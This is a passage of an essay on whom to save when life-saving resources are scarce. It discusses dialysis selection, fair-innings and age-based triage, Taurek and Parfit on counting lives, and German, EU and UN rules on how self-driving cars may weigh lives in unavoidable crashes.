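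People with poor prospects pay taxes too, which weakens the investment argument. Marc Basson, a utilitarian who takes a similar view, replies that those people still gain, because the patients chosen for treatment will do more for everyone. But a taxpayer dying of kidney failure would benefit little from that. Taurek draws nearly the opposite conclusion from shared ownership. He imagines islanders who have all paid for an evacuation ship, and a proposal that medical researchers, managers and people with an IQ above 120 should board first. He says such a policy plainly doesn't treat the owners equally, whatever the reasons for it.

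James Childress answered Rescher in 1970 with a defence of choosing by lot or by order of arrival. He argued that ranking people by usefulness reduces them to their social roles, and that patients could no longer trust doctors who were weighing their value to others. He also doubted that any committee could rank patients this way, because it would have to free itself of prejudice, decide how much a promising poet counts compared with a dentist, and predict what each would achieve. The theologian Paul Ramsey also defended random selection in 1970, in *The Patient as Person*.

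Basson thinks a long-serving committee could learn from its mistakes. That seems optimistic, because although the committee can discover that a patient it chose was disappointing, it will hardly ever find out what a patient it turned away would have done with another thirty years.

*Whose Life Should We Save When Technology Is Scarce?*, a 1986 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, warned that if people refuse to compare candidates, selection will either be random or favour the rich and well connected. But a lottery gives the rich no advantage once they are in it. In Seattle, comparing candidates did not keep money out of the decision either. A former patient, writing for the National Kidney Foundation, recalls that the family had to have adequate insurance or put up $30,000.

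Childress hoped that if the rich had to take their chances with everybody else, they might pay to end the shortage. Congress instead paid to end it in 1972 by extending Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to kidney patients. By 1987 the programme was treating 85,000 of them at a cost of $2.4 billion a year. The committee's banker had said in 1962 that all the kidney patients could be treated if Congress provided the money.

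### Discrimination, and what a rule tells people

Someone who doubts the equal-worth argument could still object to a fixed rule that favours women or executives. A rescuer who saves a woman makes one choice, but the same preference in every car would put all men at greater risk on every journey, and they could do nothing to escape it. A rule based on the average lifespans of men and women would also treat each man as if he were average. A rule based on status would place the extra danger on people who are already worse off in most other ways.

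One reply is that women are owed something for past injustice, which may explain some of the answers in Graso's experiments. But the man the car hits may have had no part in that injustice, and the woman it spares may not have suffered from it. A rule that mentions sex in order to even out people's chances is easier to defend. In the shipwrecks Elinder and Erixson studied, for example, women may have died more often than men partly because fewer of them could swim. An officer who held lifeboat seats for women might have been correcting that disadvantage without thinking their lives worth more. Holding seats for anyone who was slow to reach the boats would have corrected it more accurately.

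People also learn from a rule how they are ranked. Childress thought that a patient could bear losing a lottery more easily than hearing that others were worth more to the community. Basson answers that the people a committee chooses may at least feel that they deserve to live, but that doesn't seem to make up for what the others would feel. The minister on Seattle's committee said that if he met a man he had voted against, he would explain his reasons, but the explanation would probably not console the man.

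The objection that ranking insults people supports the other objections but can't replace them. If the insult were the only thing wrong with ranking, a government could solve the problem by keeping the rule secret, but secrecy would surely make it worse. People can also interpret the same rule differently. Some take "women first" as a courtesy, and others as a claim that women are helpless.

### Wrongdoers and careless pedestrians

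Rescher wanted past services to count even when the patient would do nothing more for society, which makes them a question of what the patient deserves. In a footnote he quotes another writer's remark that it would be nonsense to say there is little to choose between Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, and Adolf Hitler. Most people would agree, but few choices involve such extremes. A rescuer who leaves a burglar to die for his crimes in effect adds a death penalty without hearing any evidence, whereas a court hears evidence before convicting him and then imposes a limited sentence.

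Responsibility for the danger differs from sex or social contribution. When somebody has to bear a danger, it seems fairer for it to fall on the person who created it than on someone who did nothing. In Thomson's example, gangsters have tied a man to the side track, and they could hardly complain if the bystander left the trolley running towards them. The equal-worth argument is compatible with this, because its third premise covers only sex and standing, not conduct.

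The same reasoning may not apply to a pedestrian who crosses on red. Suppose a car can hit either that pedestrian or someone waiting on the pavement. If the car chooses at random, the person on the pavement can fairly complain of bearing half of a risk that the other person helped to create. But crossing on red is a small fault, and many people who do it expect no harm to anyone. A child who runs after a ball is hardly at fault, and an adult may have misread the signal or been fleeing from somebody. A car could perhaps detect that the light was red, but not why the pedestrian crossed.

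It therefore seems defensible to let clear carelessness decide between two adults when all else is equal. That is very different from giving careless people less protection in general, for example by hitting two of them to spare one careful pedestrian.

### The only doctor at a disaster

Even Childress allowed an exception to his lottery, for people who are indispensable to the community. In wartime these might include the president, a key diplomat or a scientist whose research the country needs to survive. He required that the person be so indispensable that we would take the treatment back from somebody who already had it. The Queensborough essay points out that Childress does not say whether a scientist on the verge of curing cancer would qualify. If she would, the exception begins to look like a way of ranking people by social worth.

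A more limited case shows what makes the exception attractive. Ten people are badly hurt in a remote place, and a rescuer has the supplies to treat only one. One of the ten is a doctor who, once treated, could save three of the other nine. If the rescuer draws lots among all ten, each of the others survives either by winning the draw or by being among the doctor's three patients after the doctor wins it:

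1/10 + (1/10 × 3/9) = 4/30, or about 13 per cent

If the rescuer treats the doctor first, and the doctor then draws lots, each of the nine has a chance of 3/9.

| Rule | Doctor's chance | Each other person's chance | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw lots among all ten | 10% | 13% | 1.3 |
| Treat the doctor first | 100% | 33% | 4 |

The nine have good reason to want the doctor treated first, even if they don't think the doctor's life is worth more than theirs. That reason would disappear if the doctor's hands were too badly injured to work. They would not have the same reason to put an executive first, because doing so would cut their own chance from 10 per cent to nothing, and any benefit would go to people who were never in danger.

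The example also counts against one of Childress's own arguments. He claimed that people who didn't know their own talents would have to choose a lottery, because only a lottery gives everyone an equal opportunity. But if they wanted to survive, they would choose to treat the doctor first, because that raises everyone's chances.

So the exception need not become a ranking by social worth if it applies only when the priority improves the chances of the people it puts second. The doctor at the disaster meets this condition, but the cancer researcher usually doesn't. The doctors in the Moral Machine don't meet it either, because its dilemmas show nobody else waiting for treatment.

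If a researcher were certain to save thousands of lives next year, the limit would still require a lottery between her and a stranger, which many people would find absurd. They could allow a second exception for large and certain benefits to outsiders, but that would mean giving up the second premise in such cases. They would then avoid ranking people generally only because it is hard to know who will save thousands, and that practical obstacle could in principle disappear.

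### Can someone reject ranking and still count numbers?

The case for treating the doctor first appeals to people who think it is better for four people to survive than one. Taurek wouldn't accept that reason. He says he would toss his coin even if saving David meant losing fifty others instead of five. He compares saving the larger group to saving people in order of IQ or social importance, because he thinks neither policy shows equal concern for each person's survival. If he is right, anyone who rejects ranking lives should also reject choosing whom to save by the number of lives saved.

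Taurek argues, among other things, that if David owned the drug, he would do nothing wrong by taking it himself instead of giving it to the five. He infers that anyone else who owned it could also give it to David. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that only David has this permission, because he would have to give up his own life to save the five. A stranger who gives them the drug gives up nothing comparable.

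Taurek also denies that separate losses add up, because nobody suffers all five deaths and each of the five would lose no more by dying than David would. Parfit replies that someone might reasonably judge fifty minor headaches in one life to be worse than one migraine. If the fifty headaches were spread across fifty people, there would be about as much suffering, and he sees no reason why it should matter less. He also claims that equality itself supports counting the numbers: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

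Muñoz thinks equality supports neither saving the larger group nor Taurek's view over the other. He borrows a test from voting theory called anonymity, which says that a voting rule treats people as equals if the result stays the same when two voters swap preferences. Majority rule passes, and so does a rule that requires unanimity, since it gives everyone the same veto. Saving the larger group resembles majority rule. Taurek's view resembles the unanimity rule, because one person's opposing interest is enough to remove any duty to save the many. A rule that gave extra weight to the preferences of women or executives would fail. Equality in this sense rules out ranking by sex or status but doesn't settle whether numbers should count, so Taurek's comparison with IQ fails.

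People who think numbers should count therefore need a further reason, and Kamm offers one. With one person on each side, the choice is a tie. If another person joins one side and we still treat it as a tie, her presence has made no difference, and we seem to have ignored her. Muñoz replies that under a unanimity rule she has the same veto as everyone else, so nobody has singled her out for neglect. He concludes that counting may be a basic moral commitment that no neutral argument can establish, though he finds Taurek's view close to incredible.

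Taurek supplies a more practical reason himself. A coastguard captain can reach either a large group at one end of an island or a handful of people at the other. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to save the larger group, if the islanders agreed to that policy before anyone knew where they would be. Someone equally likely to be any of the six people in the drug case could compare the rules in the same way:

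| Rule | Chance of surviving before you know who you are |
|---|---|
| Save the five | 5/6, or 83% |
| Give each person one ticket and save the winner's whole group | (5/6 × 5/6) + (1/6 × 1/6), or 72% |
| Toss a coin between the groups | 1/2, or 50% |

The second rule is a weighted lottery, which makes the larger group more likely to survive while still giving David a chance. Saunders (2009) supports this compromise in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*.

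People would not agree so easily to a policy of saving executives first, because most already know that they are not executives. Most participants in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted a car to count numbers but ignore sex. Wanting both is consistent if people expect to be in the larger group more often than the smaller one. Taurek points out that the islanders' agreement fails if some of them know that they will always live at the sparsely populated end. A person who nearly always walks alone could likewise object to a rule that favours full cars.

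## Is preferring the young any more defensible?

A rule that saves the young first, unlike one that saves executives first, need not disadvantage the same people all their lives, because everyone who lives long enough is young and then old. If the rule lasts a lifetime, the same person gains from it at 20 and loses by it at 75. In *Justice between Age Groups*, the philosopher Norman Daniels (1983) explains that an age rule operates within a life, whereas a rule based on sex or race operates between lives.

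This weakens one objection to preferring the young, but it isn't a reason to prefer them. It also fails for people who die early, since a child who dies at two never enjoys the advantages of being 20. Philosophers and health economists have offered four main reasons for the preference, which support different rules.

### More years of life

The simplest argument starts from the good that a rescue does:

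1. It is better for a person to live more years than fewer.
2. When not everyone can survive, one should do the most good possible.
3. Younger people usually have more years left.
4. So one should usually save the younger person.

Age matters here only as a guide to the years left.

Adding up years can also favour a large group whose members each gain very little. In *The Value of Life*, the British philosopher John Harris (1985) imagines a choice between giving 121,000 people one more month each and 1,000 people ten more years each. The first option yields 121,000 months and the second 120,000, so anyone who counts only the total must choose the first. But people who want to count years are usually thinking of those with most to lose, who in this case are the 1,000.

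Harris also points out that if the world's population is stable, someone else replaces each person who dies, so saving a life adds nothing to the total number of years lived. A defender can reply that the years matter for their worth to the person who would live them, not for their addition to the total. That seems right, but it raises the question of whether a year matters more when it goes to someone who has lived few.

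### A fair innings

Harris uses the phrase "fair innings" for a reasonable share of life, which he sets at 70 years. In his view, anyone who dies sooner has missed something they were owed, and any years after 70 are a bonus. If only one of two people can live, and only one has reached 70, the younger would suffer the greater injustice by dying. But Harris would toss a coin between a patient of 30 and one of 40, because neither has reached 70.

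The 30-year-old might object that, to her, 40 years already looks like a generous innings. If that objection succeeds, so does a 20-year-old's objection to her, and the rule becomes "always save the younger". Harris considers the reply that if most people need seven minutes to run a mile, someone who gets four minutes has no fairer a chance than someone who gets three. He finds this only partly convincing, because people value the distance they cover in life as well as finishing the course. In the end he leaves the threshold vague and would put the younger person first only if no reasonable person would doubt that the other is nearing old age and the younger one is not.

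In *Intergenerational Equity*, the health economist Alan Williams (1997) made the fair innings idea a matter of degree and counted the quality of a life as well as its length. Tsuchiya (2000) explains in *QALYs and ageism* that Williams multiplies each patient's gain by a weight, which is above 1 for people who will otherwise fall short of a fair innings and below 1 for those who have exceeded it. The weights depend on how much total health people would give up to make lifetimes more equal.

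A simple weight of this kind would be the fair innings, here 70 years, divided by the patient's lifespan without treatment. For two dying patients, the weight would be 70/20 = 3.5 at age 20 and 70/75 = 0.93 at age 75. Five more years for the younger patient would count as 17.5 and ten more for the older as 9.3, so the younger would have priority. If she could gain only one year, her total would be 3.5 and the older patient would have priority. Williams concluded that fairness between generations requires more discrimination against the elderly than efficiency alone would.

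### Planning one's own life

Daniels, who developed his argument further in a 1988 book, asks how you would spread a fixed amount of health care over your whole life. You must decide in advance, without knowing your present age, health or wealth. Daniels thinks you would rather improve your chance of reaching a normal lifespan than your chance of living beyond it. If that choice is prudent for each person, he argues, a lasting institution that follows it treats age groups fairly.

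In a made-up example, everyone has a one in ten chance of kidney failure at 30, when treatment would give them another 50 years, and the same chance at 80, when it would give them five. There are only enough machines to treat about half the patients.

| Rule | Die of kidney failure at 30 | Die of kidney failure at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw lots among all patients | About 5 in 100 | About 5 in 100 |
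| Treat the 30-year-olds first | None | 10 in 100 |

The second rule adds a risk of about 5 per cent that you will lose five years at the end of your life, but removes a similar risk that you will die young and lose 50 years. You can accept it without believing that an old person's life is worth less. Daniels adds that if you forgo expensive technology in old age, you might spend some of the savings on help at home, which could make those years much better.

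In *Justice Between Age Groups* (2013), the philosopher Nancy Jecker surveys several objections to this argument. One is that people who are already old when such a rule begins are disadvantaged by it without having benefited from it. Daniels answers that every generation goes without the best technology at some stage and has a better chance of getting it at others, but he concedes that the exchange is less favourable when medicine advances quickly. Another objection is that people's preferences and even personalities can change so much that a young planner may have little authority over the old person she becomes.

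Jecker's own objection is that babies and many people with severe dementia could never take part in the planning, so nobody can claim the plan is justifiable to people at every stage of life. This seems to count more against the claim that everyone would consent to the plan than against the claim that it is good for them. In *Ageing and terminal illness*, Davies makes a more damaging objection, that Daniels must assume everyone will live to the same age. A prudent person would hardly plan on that assumption, since dying early is one of the main risks to plan for.

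Daniels also limits the argument to basic institutions that distribute resources over whole lifetimes. He says it does not justify "piecemeal use of age criteria" by individual doctors or hospitals. A passer-by who saves a child instead of a pensioner therefore can't appeal to the argument, though it might support a permanent public rule.

### Why put a 20-year-old before a baby?

The arguments from years left and from years already lived both favour babies, but many people would save an older child first. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, try to accommodate that judgement in what they call the complete lives system. It combines five principles:

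- give priority to the young;
- consider how long each patient is likely to live after treatment;
- save more lives rather than fewer;
- draw lots between roughly equal candidates;
- in a public health emergency, give priority to people whose work will save others.

The system gives people between roughly 15 and 40 the best chance of treatment, and the youngest and oldest a smaller one. Persad and colleagues give two reasons for putting adolescents before infants. The first is that parents and teachers have spent years raising and educating an adolescent, and this effort will be wasted if she dies. The second is that she has developed a personality and formed long-term plans that she needs a complete life to fulfil.

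The appeal to investment is uncomfortably close to Rescher's view of treatment as an investment by society. It could also favour a rich teenager with expensive schooling over a poor one. Persad and colleagues avoid that result by counting the investment that people of a given age were entitled to, rather than what they received. But then it is unclear why waste matters, since nobody can waste schooling that never took place. The appeal to plans is stronger because it concerns what the adolescent herself would lose, though one could reply that the baby loses the chance to form any plans at all.

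The argument that makes age seem different from sex also fails to support putting young adults before infants. Persad and colleagues defend placing 25-year-olds ahead of 65-year-olds by pointing out that every 65-year-old was once 25. But a baby passed over for a 25-year-old has never been 25 and, if she dies, never will be. In *Standing By Our Principles* (2010), they note that even their critics Kerstein and Bognar would put adolescents before infants, though on a different basis.

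### Four patients and one place

Suppose four patients aged 2, 20, 45 and 75 need the only available treatment, and each would live to 85 with it. The middle column of the table shows whom each view puts first. The last column shows whom each view favours when the choice is between a 20-year-old who would gain five years and a 75-year-old who would gain ten.

| View | All four would live to 85 | Five years at 20 or ten years at 75? |
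|---|---|---|
| Save the most years | 2, then 20, 45 and 75 | The 75-year-old |
| Fair innings of 70 (Harris, 1985) | Draw lots among 2, 20 and 45 | The 20-year-old |
| Weighted fair innings (Williams) | 2, then 20, 45 and 75 | Depends on the weights |
| Prudent planning (Daniels) | 2, 20 and 45 before 75 | The 20-year-old |
| Complete lives (Persad and colleagues) | 20 before the others | Depends on how much the years left count |
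| Equal wish to live (Harris, later) | Draw lots among all four | Draw lots |

The last-column entries for Harris in 1985 and for Daniels follow Tsuchiya, who compared their views on a similar pair of patients. These entries are open to question, because a woman who will die at 25 has no chance of a normal lifespan with or without the treatment.

Suppose a two-year-old, a 20-year-old, a 45-year-old and a 75-year-old would all live to 85 if saved. Every argument for preferring the young favours the 20-year-old over the 75-year-old, but the arguments differ on whether the two-year-old should rank ahead of the 20-year-old, have an equal chance in a lottery or rank behind. Someone could therefore be fairly confident about saving a young adult before a pensioner but quite unsure how to choose between a toddler and a student, or between a student and a 45-year-old.

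### If everyone wants to live equally

The last row of the table comes from what Harris called the "anti-ageist" argument, which he set out alongside the fair innings argument. Harris argues that none of us knows when we will die, so each of us values "the rest of our lives", however long that proves to be. People with an equally strong wish to go on living therefore suffer the same injustice if others cut their lives short. Harris imagines a fire in a lecture theatre full of students aged 17 to 55, and thinks it would be invidious for the rescuers to shout "youngest first!".

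In 1985 he made an exception when one person had had a fair innings and the other had not. According to Holm (2024), in *The Contested Value of Life*, he later rejected the fair innings argument completely and held that age should never count.

The weak point in Harris's argument is the step from an equal wish to live to an equal loss in dying. Two people can want something equally even if one would get far more of it. Harris himself was embarrassed by the case of two patients who need the only place on a dialysis machine, which would give one six months of life and the other ten years. Many people would choose the second patient, however much the first wants those six months, but on Harris's view they should draw lots.

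Holm adds that ignoring the length of lives makes it hard to count how many are saved. During the polio epidemic in Copenhagen in 1952, people kept patients alive by pumping air into their lungs by hand, in shifts. Each new helper saved the patient's life again, so one child's life was saved several times a day. Counting the extra time she lived would avoid the problem, but Harris can't do that if the value of a life doesn't depend on its length.

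His argument is more persuasive about unfairness to people who are already unlucky. In his example, he has terminal cancer and is then hurt in an accident. The rescuers leave him to die because he has only six months left, which makes his first misfortune the reason for a second.

The same thing can happen to whole groups. *Justice, Inequality, and Health* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites older US figures in which white men in the ten healthiest counties had a life expectancy above 76.4 years, while African-American men in the ten least healthy counties had one between 57.9 and 61. A rule that compared expected years left would tend to rank these African-American men below the white men.

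Defenders of counting years could ignore such averages and consider only age and serious illness. That would stop a rule from penalising people for where they live, though not for an illness caused by poverty. Williams's weights instead favour people from groups with shorter lives. Someone troubled by the American figures therefore has a reason to prefer his version of the fair innings to a simple count of years.

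Preferring the young may also teach people to see the old as worth less. Persad and colleagues reply that it would be ageist to treat 65-year-olds differently because of stereotypes, but not because they have already had more years. This answers the charge about motives, but a rule can do harm whatever its motive. Suppose a country humiliated everyone over 70. Each citizen would get the same treatment over a complete life, yet the policy would still seem unjust. In a thesis on justice between generations, Bidadanure makes the general point that equality over complete lives cannot explain why some inequalities between age groups are wrong. Defenders of preferring the young therefore need to show that the rule is fair to old people now, as well as over their whole lives.

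### Would the same arguments rank men and women?

Women live longer than men on average, so ranking people by how many years they have left may also rank them by sex. If a woman of 45 can expect to live to 84 and a man of 45 to 80, someone who wants to save the most years has a reason to save her.

A concern for fair innings can lead to the opposite preference, for men over women. *A "fair innings" between the sexes* (Tsuchiya and Williams, 2005) reports that in most modern developed countries, women in the worst-off social class live on average at least as long as men in the best-off class. Women have more illness, especially in old age, but not enough to cancel their advantage. Tsuchiya and Williams see a prima facie case that men in most countries don't get a fair innings.

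That conclusion matters more for dividing a health budget than for an emergency. If a man and a woman of 45 are both about to die and only one can be saved, Harris's version of the fair innings argument gives no reason to prefer either, because they have lived equally long. But someone who wants to even out the lifespans of men and women as groups would have a reason to save the man.

People who accept an argument for age but reject its implications for sex have several replies.

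**Sex does not change with time.** A preference for women would not favour men at any stage of their lives. This reply works best for Daniels, because his argument depends on choices within a single life. It helps less if the only aim is to save the most years, since a year counts the same for either sex.

**Averages reveal little about individuals.** Someone's age shows exactly how many years they have had, while their sex gives only a rough idea of how many they have left. This reply works well for a fair innings argument based on years already lived, but less well for one based on years left. Age is only a statistical guide to those too, though a much better one when the age gap is wide. If a four-year difference in life expectancy between a man and a woman is too small to matter, so is the difference between two men aged 45 and 49, which is about the same.

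Tsuchiya and Williams discuss the view that one should judge health inequalities together with other inequalities, many of which are thought to disadvantage women. On that view, a man's shorter life might not entitle him to priority. They left the wider question of well-being unresolved. The same argument applies to age, since a pensioner who has had a long but miserable life could ask for that misery to be counted too.

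The test by sex is therefore hardest for people who would always save the most years of life. They must either accept a small preference for women or give a reason for sometimes saving fewer years, such as the harm discrimination does.

### Age in pandemic triage

During the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors had to decide whether age should count if intensive care ran out of beds. In June 2020 the Dutch medical organisations Federatie Medisch Specialisten and KNMG published a protocol for choosing between patients on non-medical grounds, *Draaiboek Triage op basis van niet-medische overwegingen voor IC-opname*. The ethicists who advised on it had proposed a fair innings criterion, presenting it as solidarity between generations. *The Dutch critical care triage guideline on CovID-19* describes a draft whose age limits gave older people lower priority or excluded them, but argues in its subtitle that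 this was "not necessarily discriminatory".

The Dutch cabinet disagreed with the doctors. According to a timeline from the health ministry, VWS, it did not support selection purely by age, with or without age groups, and considered a law against it. The medical organisations consulted groups representing patients and older people, and adopted a second version in November. A government letter to parliament, Rijksoverheid's *Draaiboek "Triage op basis van niet-medische overwegingen voor IC-opname"* (2021), shows that age groups were still the third criterion. If the criteria didn't settle the choice, doctors were to draw lots.

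If doctors compare age groups instead of exact ages, they need not choose by age between most patients born a year or two apart. But two patients on either side of a boundary may be only a few days apart in age, and the younger would still come first.

German medical organisations, by contrast, said that age and disability should not be decisive. Their criteria referred mainly to the patient's wishes and chance of survival, according to The Boston Pilot's report *As omicron spreads, churches welcome German court ruling on triage*. Older patients may still fare worse under such criteria if they are less likely to survive treatment, but an 80-year-old with better prospects than a 40-year-old would have priority.

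Germany later passed a federal law on triage, but the Constitutional Court declared it void in an order published in November 2025. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the court found that the law violated health workers' freedom to practise their occupation. Federal and state disability commissioners stressed in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) that the court voided the law because the federal parliament had no power to pass it, and did not examine the law's substance. They called on the German states to agree on common rules to protect disabled people.

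## What do the rules for self-driving cars say, and should they follow public opinion?

German medical organisations took the view that age should not be decisive in triage, and a similar principle is law for self-driving cars. Since 2021, a German statute has forbidden a car's accident-avoidance system to weigh lives by personal characteristics. The European Union adopted nearly the same ban in 2022. Neither rule settles whether a car may hit one person to spare five.

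### From advice to statute in Germany

In 2016 the German government appointed an Ethics Commission on automated driving, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its 2017 rules bind nobody, but they became the basis of the later law. Three of them deal with unavoidable harm:

- Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property.
- Rule 8 holds that a true dilemma, such as one life against another, depends on the particular situation, so nobody can standardise the answer or programme it in a way that is "ethically unquestionable".
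- Rule 9 forbids "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't.

Section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act, in force since July 2021, made part of this binding. A car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the car can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider how important each is and give human life the highest priority. If the choice is between human lives, the system must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

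Parliament left out the Commission's examples of personal features, its ban on offsetting victims against one another and its protection for uninvolved people. A 2022 decree partly restored that protection. If a car can save its occupants only by endangering other people, it must not treat protecting those people as less important than protecting the occupants. Before the decree, a Mercedes representative had said that the company's cars would put their occupants first.

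### The European Union's version

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving a type of fully automated vehicle. Annex II lists what the driving system must do. In an emergency, it must brake or steer to avoid foreseeable collisions and "minimise risks" to occupants and other road users. Three further points concern who bears the risk:

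- Under point 2.1.1.1, when a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system must not provide for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans".
- Under point 2.1.1.2, the protection of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to the protection of those inside.
- Under point 2.1.2, the system's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision "should" take account of how vulnerable the road users involved are.

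The first two points use "shall", the usual word for a requirement, while the "should" in the third is weaker.

The regulation is binding and applies directly in every member state. But it governs the approval of vehicles, and member states keep the right to regulate how those vehicles travel on their roads. It also covers only three uses: driving within a fixed area, driving along a fixed route, and automated parking.

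The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026, mainly to prepare for approving self-parking cars in unlimited numbers. Other driverless vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The amendment left Annex II unchanged, so the version consolidated on 24 March 2026 keeps the 2022 wording. Self-parking cars may go no faster than 30 kilometres an hour and must avoid colliding with anyone in their path, so they are unlikely to face a dilemma.

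### The United Nations, Britain, the United States and China

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists China, the European Union, Britain and the United States among the supporters. The regulations consist of two texts because countries belong to two different treaties.

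One text is a global technical regulation, which doesn't change any country's law by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety agency, explains that each country starts its own process for adopting some or all of it. The other text, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July 2026, and it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

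*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, quotes the draft's main rule for crashes, which is that a system that can't avoid a collision "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Sidley mentions no ban on weighing personal characteristics. "Severity" could mean the number of deaths or the harm to whoever is hurt worst, and a car might be unable to reduce both.

According to the drafting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the UN rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on a safety case, the manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe. The record also shows that in May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of road users. Some other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

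Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles aimed at making approved cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act doesn't specify whom a car should protect when it can't protect everyone.

According to Sidley, the United States had no federal regulation of automated driving systems as of March 2026. In 2023 Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on moral dilemmas. Arizona requires a driverless car to reach a "minimal risk condition" if its system fails, but this concerns how to stop safely rather than whom to hit. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters for the update, on subjects from roadworks to accessible design, but none is devoted to unavoidable harm.

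China's representative told the UN forum that the country's own regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, as GlobalAutoRegs records.

### The ruling on hijacked aircraft

German lawyers are reluctant to weigh lives against each other, in large part because of a case about hijacked planes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a passenger plane, but only if someone meant to use the plane to kill people and nothing else would stop it. The Federal Constitutional Court struck this power down in February 2006.

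The judges gave two reasons. The federal parliament had no authority to permit such a use of the armed forces, and killing innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life and their human dignity, which Article 1 of the German constitution declares inviolable. The state would be treating these people as mere objects in an operation to save others.

One argument for the power was that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The court replied that human life has the same constitutional protection however long a person has left to live. That reasoning also counts against ranking by age, at least when the state does the killing. If someone with ten minutes left has full protection, so does someone with ten years. But the judges held that shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would not treat them as objects, because they would be suffering the consequences of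 their own decisions.

The Ethics Commission relied on this ruling, but Kirchmair thinks the comparison is misleading. A missile kills particular people, and their deaths are almost certain. A car's programmers work long before any crash, don't know who will be in it, and can usually change only the probability that somebody will be hurt. The Commission accepted part of this. It argued that a programme that lowers the risk to every road user equally is in the interests even of those it later kills, as long as nobody could have identified them beforehand.

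### May a car count lives?

The Commission could not give one consistent answer. It argued that cars might be programmed to minimise the number of victims, but refused to conclude that anyone may sacrifice one person to save several, even in an emergency. It then suggested an exception for cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the car can reduce the number killed. Its members openly disagreed about this.

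Parliament avoided the question of whether a car may sacrifice some people to save a larger number. The Road Traffic Act neither forbids this nor requires a car to protect as many people as possible. The duty to "minimise risks" in EU law might include steering towards the smaller group, but Kirchmair points out that it can also be read more narrowly.

His main criticism is that if the law doesn't decide, manufacturers will. They have no authority to make such decisions for everyone else, and they have good commercial reasons to avoid the subject. He argues for a public rule from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to protect life as well as not to take it:

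1. The state must take reasonable measures to reduce deadly risks on the roads.
2. Whatever it decides about dilemmas, including deciding nothing, some people will die whom another rule would have saved.
3. Before a crash, nobody knows who will be in the smaller group, and protecting the larger group means fewer deaths overall.
4. So the duty to protect life favours protecting the larger group.

Kirchmair thinks the Convention neither requires nor prohibits such a rule, and that only the European Court of Human Rights could settle the matter. He finds some support for the rule in the court's judgment on the 2002 siege of a Moscow theatre, where Russian forces used a gas that endangered the hostages as well as the terrorists. The court accepted the use of gas because the hostages had a real chance of surviving. But the gas was also meant to rescue the hostages, as Kirchmair concedes, while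 a swerve does nothing to help the pedestrian it kills.

The third step is also complicated, because someone who usually walks alone would gain little from the rule. The Commission's argument about shared interests depends on everyone benefiting equally, while Kirchmair's argument from the state's duty requires only that fewer people die overall. He could therefore defend the rule to this person, but not by claiming that she would have chosen it for her own safety.

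One of his supporting arguments fails. He suggests that the law already counts lives because it punishes genocide differently from murder, but genocide is defined by the intention to destroy a group, not by the number of victims. His complaint about manufacturers is much stronger. If parliament finds every answer objectionable, leaving the choice to a company doesn't make it any more acceptable.

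### Careless pedestrians

Neither the German Act nor the EU regulation defines "personal characteristics". Crossing against a red light is conduct, so on an ordinary reading the ban doesn't prevent a car from favouring people who obey the signal.

The ruling on hijacked aircraft gives this reading some support, because the judges distinguished attackers from passengers by what they had done. That doesn't make every treatment of careless pedestrians acceptable, since someone who misjudges a traffic light isn't attacking anybody. A car that used apparent age or an unsteady walk to predict who was likely to be careless would still be using personal characteristics.

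### Does vulnerability bring age back in?

The EU's point about vulnerability seems to be about road users who have no car around them, whatever their age, even though children and old people are also vulnerable in the everyday sense. Elsewhere in Annex II, the examples of vulnerable road users are pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation also adopts the definitions of an earlier EU law, in which the term covers people on foot, on bicycles and on motorcycles.

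However, point 2.1.2 refers to the vulnerability of the road users "involved", which could include how badly a particular person would be hurt. Suppose, using made-up figures, that an impact at a certain speed would kill three in ten 80-year-olds but one in ten 30-year-olds. A car programmed to minimise expected deaths that had to hit either an 80-year-old or a 30-year-old would hit the 30-year-old. Its programming would give both lives equal weight but use age to predict the harm.

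The Ethics Commission's ban on any "distinction" by age or physical constitution would rule this out. The legal ban on "weighting" is less clear, because one could argue that the car weighs probabilities of death and not people. If the law allows such predictions, a car that used them would often protect the old at the expense of young adults, the reverse of what most people choose in surveys.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) goes through the regulation for the European Commission's research centre but gives no guidance on its emergency rules. A later addendum on testing (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives none either. National authorities approve vehicles by spot-checking the manufacturer's documents and running selected tests, so two authorities could interpret the same words differently.

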